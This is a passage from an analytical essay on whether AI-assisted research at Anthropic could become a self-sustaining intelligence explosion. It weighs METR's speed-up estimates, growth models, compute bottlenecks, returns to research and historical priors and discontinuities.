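Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. In the past, hiring and growth in computing power made up for this. Now researchers are using up the easier ideas faster, so they need more and more labour just to hold the new pace, and Anthropic can't hire that quickly. The uplift from AI must therefore have risen since the acceleration began, and Cotra's rough guess is that it has reached about 10. This would be like each researcher getting ten days' work done every day. That is much more than a team with ten times as many researchers could do, because a larger team loses time to coordination and some work has to happen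 in sequence.

The square in the calculation makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. Like the example above, the table assumes that chips and methods previously contributed equally. It also attributes all the acceleration to AI and leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall pace compared with before | Speed of improvement in methods | Labour uplift if experiment compute is unchanged | Labour uplift if experiment compute rises by the same factor |
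|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 3.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 |

Every pace in the table is one that METR either estimated or said would not surprise it. An uplift of ten is plausible if the overall pace has doubled, but if the pace is only 1.4 times what it was, the same reasoning gives an uplift of about 3. If AI caused only 80 per cent of a doubling, the uplift would be 6.8.

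Cotra finds some support in informal Slack polls from October 2026, in which Anthropic staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. But staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A few very high votes can also raise an average a lot. METR had previously found that developers felt faster while they were getting slower, so the match between 10 and 12 is weak evidence.

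The table's last column matters because of an objection in Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a sensible company will give them more chips for testing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by experiment compute to the power 0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour supplies 55 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent gives 44 per cent, and Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half.

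The extra chips could also be counted as an effect of AI, since Anthropic would have had less use for them if its researchers had stayed slow. This choice matters little for explaining the past year, but it matters for predicting what happens next, because an acceleration that needs a matching increase in chips can't outpace the chip supply for long.

### Other evidence that the effect may be smaller

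AI progress has sped up before, when AI did little of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability, using data up to April 2026. For each measure, Epoch fitted a straight line and several faster-growing curves to the earlier results, then checked which best predicted the later ones. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures, which were the Epoch index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

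Two straight lines fit these three measures best, one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and one for models that don't. The line for reasoning models rose 2 to 3 times as fast. Developers released the first reasoning models in 2024, when Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so automation can hardly explain the faster rise. It came from a change in how people trained and ran models, and from using more computing power for each answer.

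A change in method can therefore produce an acceleration as large as the one METR found. This doesn't refute METR, whose staff saw internal evidence about causes and already thought other factors had mattered in late 2025. But a faster benchmark trend is not in itself a sign that AI is doing the research, and outsiders can't see the evidence behind METR's 80 per cent figure.

Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, so recent training may not have prepared them for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect. Still, all three measures that did accelerate depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers have worked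 hard on those skills, and abilities that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly.

Counting discoveries would avoid the problems of benchmarks. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Such records can show whether AI is producing useful results in the wider world. They are less suited to measuring progress inside an AI company, which has good reason to keep better training methods secret.

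### What people still do

Most of the acceleration METR describes comes from AI helping people with their research. According to Bot Mutiny, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. But researchers at Anthropic told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

Anthropic says that people are still better than AI at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising when an approach is a dead end. One employee says that people have the ideas, and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. In the supervision study, the agents needed people mainly to pick a question worth answering and to define what counted as a good answer.

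As models produce more work, people spend more of their time checking it. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew. The company now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

The tasks AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole research process can get, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If a researcher spent a tenth of their time before AI on thinking and discussion that AI can't speed up, they could become at most ten times as fast, even if everything else were instant. If the share was a quarter, they could become at most four times as fast. So a tenfold uplift requires AI to speed up nearly everything a researcher does, including much of the judgement, or researchers to make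 up for slow judgement by running many more experiments.

Anthropic argues that great new ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a model with no research taste could still speed up research a great deal. But experiments need chips, and Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Brinsa also points out that ten quick experiments can still yield nothing worth keeping. When experiments take little effort to write but a lot of computing power to run, choosing the right one becomes more valuable.

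Some forecasters expect models to take over that choice as well. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. For that to happen, models would have to do much better than 20 per cent against researchers who already know what to do next.

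## Estimating whether the feedback would accelerate or fade

METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace. Even with a real feedback loop, that pace could double again, hold steady or fall back. Better models speed up research on the next ones, but researchers also use up the easier ideas. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or training chips. Contrary to Good, they note that even fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee it.

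### A model with one exponent

Let S stand for how efficiently AI software uses its chips. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of a model, and all of those copies can work as researchers. The simplest model assumes that AI already does research as well as people and that the number of chips stays fixed. Then

growth rate of S = k × S^e

The growth rate is the percentage by which S grows each month, and k sets the starting speed. The exponent e is the gain from more AI labour minus the loss from ideas getting harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, derives this form from a standard economic model of innovation. In that model, the gain is λ (lambda) and the loss is β (beta), so e = λ − β. Economists usually put λ at 1 or less, because people working on the same problem at once partly duplicate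 one another's work.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. When S doubles, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 1.62 and the harder ideas multiply it by 0.71. Growth is then 1.15 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If β is 0.9 instead, e is −0.2 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes six months in both cases.

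| | e = 0.2 | e = 0 | e = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 20.9 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | 46 months | never | never |

The model must stop being accurate before month 46, when it predicts that S becomes infinite. With e at −0.2, the loop still improves software a thousandfold, but this takes ten years and the pace falls throughout. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on because their second doublings differ by less than two months.

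This model treats better software only as more copies of the same researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a second effect, in which more capable models take over tasks that only people could do before. Extra copies can't do the tasks left to people, so acceleration then depends on how quickly the share of those tasks shrinks.

### A minimum time for each turn of the loop

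In the table, the doublings eventually take weeks, then hours, then seconds. Real improvements can't happen that fast, because running experiments and training the next model take time. Suppose each turn of the loop doubles S and no turn can take less than three months. With e at 0.2, the doubling time falls from six months to three over the first five turns, which take about 23 months in total. After that, each doubling takes three months, so growth is exponential. By month 46, when the model without this minimum reached infinity, software would have improved more than 4,000-fold.

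*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves a general version of this result. However much each turn improves the software, growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Suppose every turn took three months, and successive turns multiplied S by 2, 4, 16 and 256. Software would be over 32,000 times as good after a year. If the pattern continued, growth would outrun any exponential, but S would still be finite on every date. So a minimum generation time produces plain exponential growth only if the gain from each turn is also limited.

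The paper puts the generation time of a feedback loop at seconds for redesigning a scaffold, months for improving pre-training, and decades for designing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes a model good at research, so they are likely to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. In the coding agent ELITE, for example, the first accepted change brought most of the gain. Sustained acceleration therefore probably requires the slower loops to speed up too.

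None of this makes the pace safe. The paper notes that even if AI made research permanently ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone used to make in a decade.

### Whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips

Adding AI researchers helps less if they have to wait for chips to run their experiments. How much less depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of chips to staff when staff become one per cent more expensive relative to chips. If it is above 1, economists call the inputs substitutes, and researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

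The table shows how this affects research effort when labour grows but experiment compute doesn't. The two inputs start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity by comparing the computing power used per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 with the cost of staff relative to chips. In their first version, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that labour and chips are easy to substitute for each other.

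The second version assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest current models, so progress depends on how many such experiments a company can afford. The price of a calculation fell steeply over the decade, but models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to the cost of staff. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

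The same records support opposite answers, depending on whether small experiments can guide the training of large models. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. According to a later estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't affect the elasticities if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both elasticities could be wrong, the second one badly.

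The exponent e in the simple model does not account for this. If the elasticity is 1 and labour has half the weight, only half of λ counts. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, e then falls from 0.2 to −0.15, which turns runaway growth into a slowdown. If the elasticity is below 1, acceleration would eventually require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If ideas did get easier to find in this way, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

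METR's estimate gives some evidence against the most severe compute bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which shouldn't happen if extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. But growth in experiment compute may have sped up, as Tadepalli argued. Davidson also thinks a milder bottleneck remains plausible, in which chips eventually cap progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test for such a cap.

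Training compute may impose a separate limit, because some better methods work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further does nothing until the developer has more chips. Real methods seem to depend partly on compute in this way, since measured progress has been faster in large models than in small ones. This dependence could be inherent to AI, or it could reflect what researchers looked for while their computing power was growing quickly. In the latter case, researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find methods that suit it.

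In practice, the supply of chips isn't fixed. Better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues include this as another feedback loop. It is slower than the software loop and depends on electricity, capital and politics. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Estimates of returns to research

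Returns to research can be measured as the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software doubles each time research effort doubles, returns are 1. In the simple model, returns equal λ/β, so e is positive exactly when returns are above 1. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, returns are 1.4.

The Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, found that AI software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown. In their model, this is enough for progress to accelerate after full automation, and AI could then produce much more advanced systems within months on the same chips. They treat fixed computing power as one of two major obstacles. According to Whitfill and Wu, a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI found that returns to research could be high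 enough for such acceleration, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied by field.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate returns of about 1, the borderline between accelerating and fading. They use an estimate that training methods become three times as efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same capability with a third of the computing power. The number of researchers and the computing power used for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is about 1.

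They then calculate how much each new model must raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself. Each tripling in the quality of methods adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With returns of 1, research effort must also triple over those seven points, which requires research productivity to rise by about 15 per cent per point, measured as a continuous rate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

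The observed figure is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If AI made little difference to productivity then and Anthropic's staff now get four times as much done, as they reported in the company's poll, productivity has risen by about 9 per cent per point. The true average may be lower still, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and people's work is only one input to research.

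However, the recent rate could be higher than the average. If the first eight points had raised productivity by 40 per cent and the last eight had supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent rate would be about 14 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the rate has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The required figure is no more certain, because researchers disagree about how fast methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and the table shows what each would imply if research effort tripled every year.

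| Yearly improvement in methods | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training, small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training, the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | Pre-training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, the observed 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year, the requirement in the last row would rise to 11 per cent, and 9 per cent would again be too low. The inputs are too uncertain for the calculation to show which side of the borderline Anthropic is on.

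### Thorstad and Lambert against runaway growth

Thorstad (2024), a philosopher, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of runaway growth assume extraordinary growth without extraordinary evidence, though he doesn't call it impossible. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Even steady exponential growth is slower than people tend to imagine, since a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

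Growth also has to continue for long enough. In 1960, researchers fitted a runaway growth curve to world population figures and projected that population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect population to level off at around 11 billion. The early figures fitted the curve well but didn't indicate that growth would slow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, although it takes the possibility of an explosion seriously. Whether growth runs away depends on how the loop behaves at every later level of capability, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out runaway growth without strong assumptions about behavior beyond that range.

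Thorstad's second point is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Agricultural research spending in developed countries rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. For computer chips, a given amount of research produced an eighteenth as much progress in 2014 as in 1971.

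The chip example is weaker evidence that the feedback would fade than it seems. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, growing roughly three-million-fold over 43 years, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace grew about 18-fold. That is more than 21 doublings of capacity for about four doublings of effort, or returns of around 5. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while returns stay far above 1. If AI workers had done the research and their number had grown in step with chip capacity, the loop could have accelerated, at least until the time needed to build new factories held it back. The farming figures give less support for acceleration, because the pace of improvement fell even as research effort grew. AI software could resemble either case, so estimates of its own returns are better evidence than analogies with other industries.

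Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models already help to improve themselves, but calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because friction reduces each gain. A runaway loop has to continue by itself, produce larger improvements each time and not lose efficiency. Lambert expects none of these conditions to hold, and he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

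His first source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. In the later stages of training, he says, over 90 per cent of the challenge is gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that AutoML, a set of techniques for choosing model designs automatically, attracted enthusiasm but never changed his own job as a researcher.

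Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar effect as a growth spurt. If two training processes cost the same and AI can improve only one, then by the logic of Amdahl's law, even eliminating that process's cost would only halve the total. Progress is fast while that process improves, then stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other.

Lambert's second source of friction is that adding more agents in parallel has limited value. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can make use of thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to suggest the same solutions. The third source of friction is that people decide who gets the chips. A company might let agents run an experiment costing under a million dollars a day, but no company is likely to let them spend billions of dollars on research without supervision.

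These frictions correspond to terms already in the model. Duplicated work lowers λ, improvements that stay narrow lower the returns, and control over chips limits experiment compute. Each makes acceleration less likely, but Lambert doesn't estimate their size, and e could be positive even with all of them included. The limit on supervision may also be temporary. In Anthropic's study on supervising stronger models, people chose the overall problem but the agents designed their own experiments, so they weren't limited by how many tasks one researcher could assign in a day.

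Lambert has since adjusted his expectations. In *Where I stand on RSI* (September 2026), he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were running thousands of agents at once, fairly productively. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (October 2026), he predicted that within a few years models would surpass people at engineering large computing clusters. He still thought this would make experiments easier without making models "dramatically different in nature". On that view, AI could greatly speed up the known ways of improving models without finding the next new one.

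### Extrapolating the measured speed-up

Cotra argues that the feedback would instead accelerate. If AI already gives Anthropic's researchers a labour uplift of about tenfold, better models will give them more, which will bring the next improvement sooner. Cotra concludes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a year.

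A simple calculation shows how such a date can come about. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at its old pace. Suppose that every further two years' worth doubles the pace again. The next two years' worth would then take six months, the one after that three months, and so on, and the series would end in October 2027. But if each step raised the pace by only 20 per cent, the series would last another five years. If no step could take less than three months, the series would never end, and Anthropic's pace would level off at eight times the old one. All three versions start from the measured doubling, so it can't show which of them will follow.

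Some forecasters still moved their dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. Before METR's estimate, the team member with the earliest forecast had given this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. The team calculates that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid automation that some of its members published in 2025.

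A date for full automation isn't a forecast of what follows it. Davidson separates the two and thinks METR's estimate should change expectations about the first more than the second. His reasoning follows the loop through three stages:

- Better models supply more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because labour seems to have grown a great deal for a modest rise in benchmark scores.
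- More labour produces more total research effort. He has raised his estimate only slightly, since compute bottlenecks may appear later.
- More effort produces better models. He has raised this estimate a little, because some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress being easier than expected.

Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that "it could still go either way". Mowshowitz puts more weight on METR's finding that no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns had yet appeared. That finding counts against an early slowdown, but METR wasn't confident in it. Many limits would also go unnoticed at twice the old pace and matter only at five or ten times that pace.

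### Measurements that would decide between them

The most useful measurement would be how much more research people get done with each new model. A company could randomly give some teams its newest model and others an older one, with equal access to chips, and repeat the trial with every generation. It would support Cotra's view if the gain per point on the capability index kept rising towards the required level, and Lambert's if the gain levelled off. The models in each trial would have to be several points apart, because a 15 per cent difference is smaller than the error ranges in METR's developer trials.

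A company could measure how far labour can replace compute by randomly varying how many researchers and how much experiment compute each team gets, but this is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. If doubling the researchers would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, a compute bottleneck is some way off. If neither change would help much without the other, the bottleneck is close.

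Missing data is the main weakness in estimates of returns to research. Outsiders have had little reliable information about training compute since 2024, and they have none on how much companies spend on running models for their own research. Companies could publish both figures. METR has classified the human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Such contests let outsiders see whether AI keeps contributing as the easy improvements run out, but outsiders can't use a small model to study limits that appear only at large scale.

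Generation time is easier to observe than any of these. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proposes that leading developers report how long each turn of the loop takes, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. If those times keep falling with each generation, one of the main limits on acceleration is weakening. If they settle at a few months, growth can still be very fast, but it can't become infinite in a finite time.

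Developers would also have to measure abilities that a program can't easily check. Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to be concentrated in a few areas, such as code, mathematics and optimising training methods. Feedback could sustain itself in those areas while models improved slowly at judging which questions are worth asking.

Measuring the pace of progress will soon provide some evidence. In the simple extrapolation that ends in October 2027, Anthropic makes progress at four times its old pace between October 2026 and April 2027. If METR repeated its measurement in April and still found a factor of about two, with no deliberate slowdown, that extrapolation would be wrong. A factor of four would be much harder to reconcile with Lambert's nearly linear progress, unless experiment compute had grown to match.

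## What the absence of recursive self-improvement today does and does not show

No AI system builds its successors without people, so full recursive self-improvement does not exist today. That does not show that the risk is remote, because partial loops already exist, in which AI systems rewrite their own scaffolds, speed up the training of their own underlying models and write most of a company's code. In experiments, nobody has yet found gains that grow from round to round.

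How much this absence matters depends on when we would expect the complete loop to have appeared if it were possible. If a working method had been within reach for decades and thousands of people had tried to build it, its absence would be strong evidence that something prevents it. But if models only became good enough in 2026, we shouldn't expect to see the loop yet.

### What sixty years without success are worth

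Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out how much a record of failure should lower an estimate of the chance of achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. The same reasoning applies to full recursive self-improvement, though that is a narrower goal, because AI might take over AI research before it can do everything else.

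The method treats each year of research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. It starts from a guess about the first year. A guess of 1 in 100 is like starting with an imaginary record of one success in 100 trials. Sixty failed years turn that into one success in 160 trials, so the chance for the next year is 1 in 160. In general, a first-year chance of 1/N becomes 1/(N + n) after n failures. (Davidson also considers starting with half an imaginary success, which makes each failure count double.)

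| Chance in the first year | Chance within the first ten years | Chance in the next year, after 60 failures | Chance within the next ten years, after 60 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 1 in 62 | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 1 in 160 | 5.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 1 in 360 | 2.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 1 in 1,060 | 0.9% |

The top row uses Laplace's rule of succession, which Davidson rejects because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. He prefers a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. In that range, sixty years of failure lower the estimate by between 6 and 38 per cent. Failure changes the estimate much only for someone who expected quick success. Anyone who now thinks the chance is tiny must have started with a low estimate, and needs a reason for it other than the lack of success.

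Even these modest reductions may be too large, because they count calendar years while the amount of research done each year keeps growing. Suppose the total amount of AI research ever done doubled six times in the past sixty years and now doubles every year, so that the next six years will contain as many doublings as the past sixty. Suppose also that two people initially gave those first sixty years a 40 per cent chance of success. After sixty years of failure, the one who counts years gives the next six a 4 per cent chance, while the one who counts doublings gives them 29 per cent.

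Davidson's own figures differ less, but in the same direction. With his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4 per cent if he treats each year as a trial, 8 per cent if he counts growth in researchers' work, and 15 per cent if he counts growth in computing power. These estimates date from 2021, and the higher ones depend on research continuing to grow.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a later post about the method, called it "useless" because nobody can say what the "first trial" was, let alone give it a sensible probability. The objection is fair if the aim is a precise forecast, but the method can still show how much past failures should change an estimate. For a wide range of starting guesses, they should change it little. The method's larger weakness, which Davidson acknowledges, is that it leaves out by design how close researchers are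 to the goal and how fast they are approaching it. Someone who knew only that full automation hadn't happened would have learned nothing new between 2021 and 2026, a period in which Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it.

### "Never" and "suddenly, later" fit the same record

A long absence gives some support to the view that full recursive self-improvement will never happen. Davidson's central estimate starts with a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible. Sixty years of failure raise that to 12 per cent if the first-year chance of success, assuming AGI is possible, is 1 in 300, and to 15 per cent if it is 1 in 100.

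The absence of a complete self-improvement loop as of 2026 doesn't help us choose between the view that one will never exist and the view that one will appear suddenly in the 2030s, because on either view nobody would have seen one by now. Someone who thought the two equally likely in 1956 should still think so, as far as this evidence goes. Only predictions that the loop would be complete by now have failed.

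A third view, that automation will arrive gradually, also predicts no complete loop yet, but it predicts partial automation and a measurable effect on the pace of research, both of which have appeared. These observations are much better evidence about the future than the absence of a complete loop, though they don't establish that one will follow.

### How the change could be abrupt

One way an abrupt change could happen is for the strength of the feedback to pass a critical value. Suppose each improvement to an AI system leads to r further improvements of the same size. Starting from one improvement, the total is 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9, and 100 when r is 0.99. When r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A small rise in r near the critical value makes a large difference to the total. The growth exponent has a similar critical value at zero,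 where growth switches from fading to accelerating.

The change can be gradual when r passes the critical value of 1. If r rises to 1.1 and each turn of the loop takes three months, the number of improvements per turn takes almost two years to double. The change is abrupt only if r rises well above 1 or each turn is short.

Another possibility is that AI takes over the last tasks that people still do. Amdahl's law gives the effect:

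speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Here a is the share of the work that AI does, measured by how long it took before automation, and s is how many times faster AI does it.

| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is 100 times as fast | If AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |
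| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

The last column shows the maximum speed-up that the remaining human work allows. If AI does its share of the work almost instantly and that share rises by nine percentage points a year, the first tenfold speed-up takes ten years and the next takes one. Somebody tracking only the speed of research would see a sudden change, even though the automation of tasks had progressed steadily throughout.

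This makes the last few tasks very important, but they are presumably last because they are hard, so they may also take the longest to automate. If AI does its share only ten times as fast, rather than instantly, automating the last ones adds little. Waiting for chips also counts as work that AI can't do instantly. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated in the spring of 2026 that engineering had become 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because progress also depends on other labour and on experiments. The formula gives about the same result if engineering accounts for about 40 per cent of the process. Even instant engineering would then make progress only 1.7 times as fast.

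### A new learning method

In the reply to Riemer and Peter, the abrupt change is a new method. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, develops this case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence but a different kind of learning algorithm will, using far less computing power and requiring very little further research.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found. He guesses that an AI system using it could train from scratch on something like one gaming chip, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using for language models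 in 2022.

He also expects little warning. Once the new method does anything that looks relevant to AGI, he thinks superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of further work and no more than two calendar years, possibly much less. He says the *AI 2027* scenario has millions of person-years of research for the same progress. He thinks the difference arises because language models gain useful abilities early by imitating human text, though this may also hold them near the level of human knowledge. In his view, a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in its games, so it would look unimpressive for a long time, and whatever took it to human level would soon take it further.

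On Byrnes's account, a sudden change doesn't require recursive self-improvement. He expects AI to become excellent at AI research through the same general competence that makes it good at everything else. It would already have passed the dangerous threshold by the time it could redesign itself, so recursive self-improvement would come too late to serve as a warning.

The hardware for a new method could already be in place. A method that runs on existing chips can spread as fast as people copy the software, because nobody has to spend years building new factories. Byrnes expects that when AGI arrives, there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of it at human speed.

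Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* raised serious objections. One accepted that today's methods are far from the limits of efficiency, but said that Byrnes had only intuition to support his claim that a small group would reach them suddenly. Another pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, so if language models do stall, there is no obvious reason to expect a replacement within ten years. A third noted that several newer network designs match the standard one without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck. A new method might also build on language models, and then part of its advantage would appear earlier and more gradually.

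The falling cost of training is one reason to expect more attempts. A reader estimated that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000, and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Many groups can afford experiments at that price. The same reader thought that such reasons alone shouldn't put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25 per cent.

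Events have also weakened one of Byrnes's assumptions. He expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, and doubted that they would find the new learning method themselves. He cited the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers with a million-dollar prize, to show how long a problem can stay unsolved even when people badly want to solve it. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, which makes it more plausible that AI could help to find a new learning method. That would connect Byrnes's scenario to the automation of research already under way.

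### How often progress has jumped

The research group AI Impacts searched for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, as Grace (2020) describes in *Discontinuous progress in history*. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a large jump as at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate in one step. Ten events clearly met that standard, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missiles.

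Such jumps were rare, occurring about once per thousand years in each trend, but they contributed 14 per cent of all progress in an average trend. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends in which they expected to find jumps. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jump. AlexNet, the image-recognition network famous for starting the current era of AI, was only a few years ahead of its trend.

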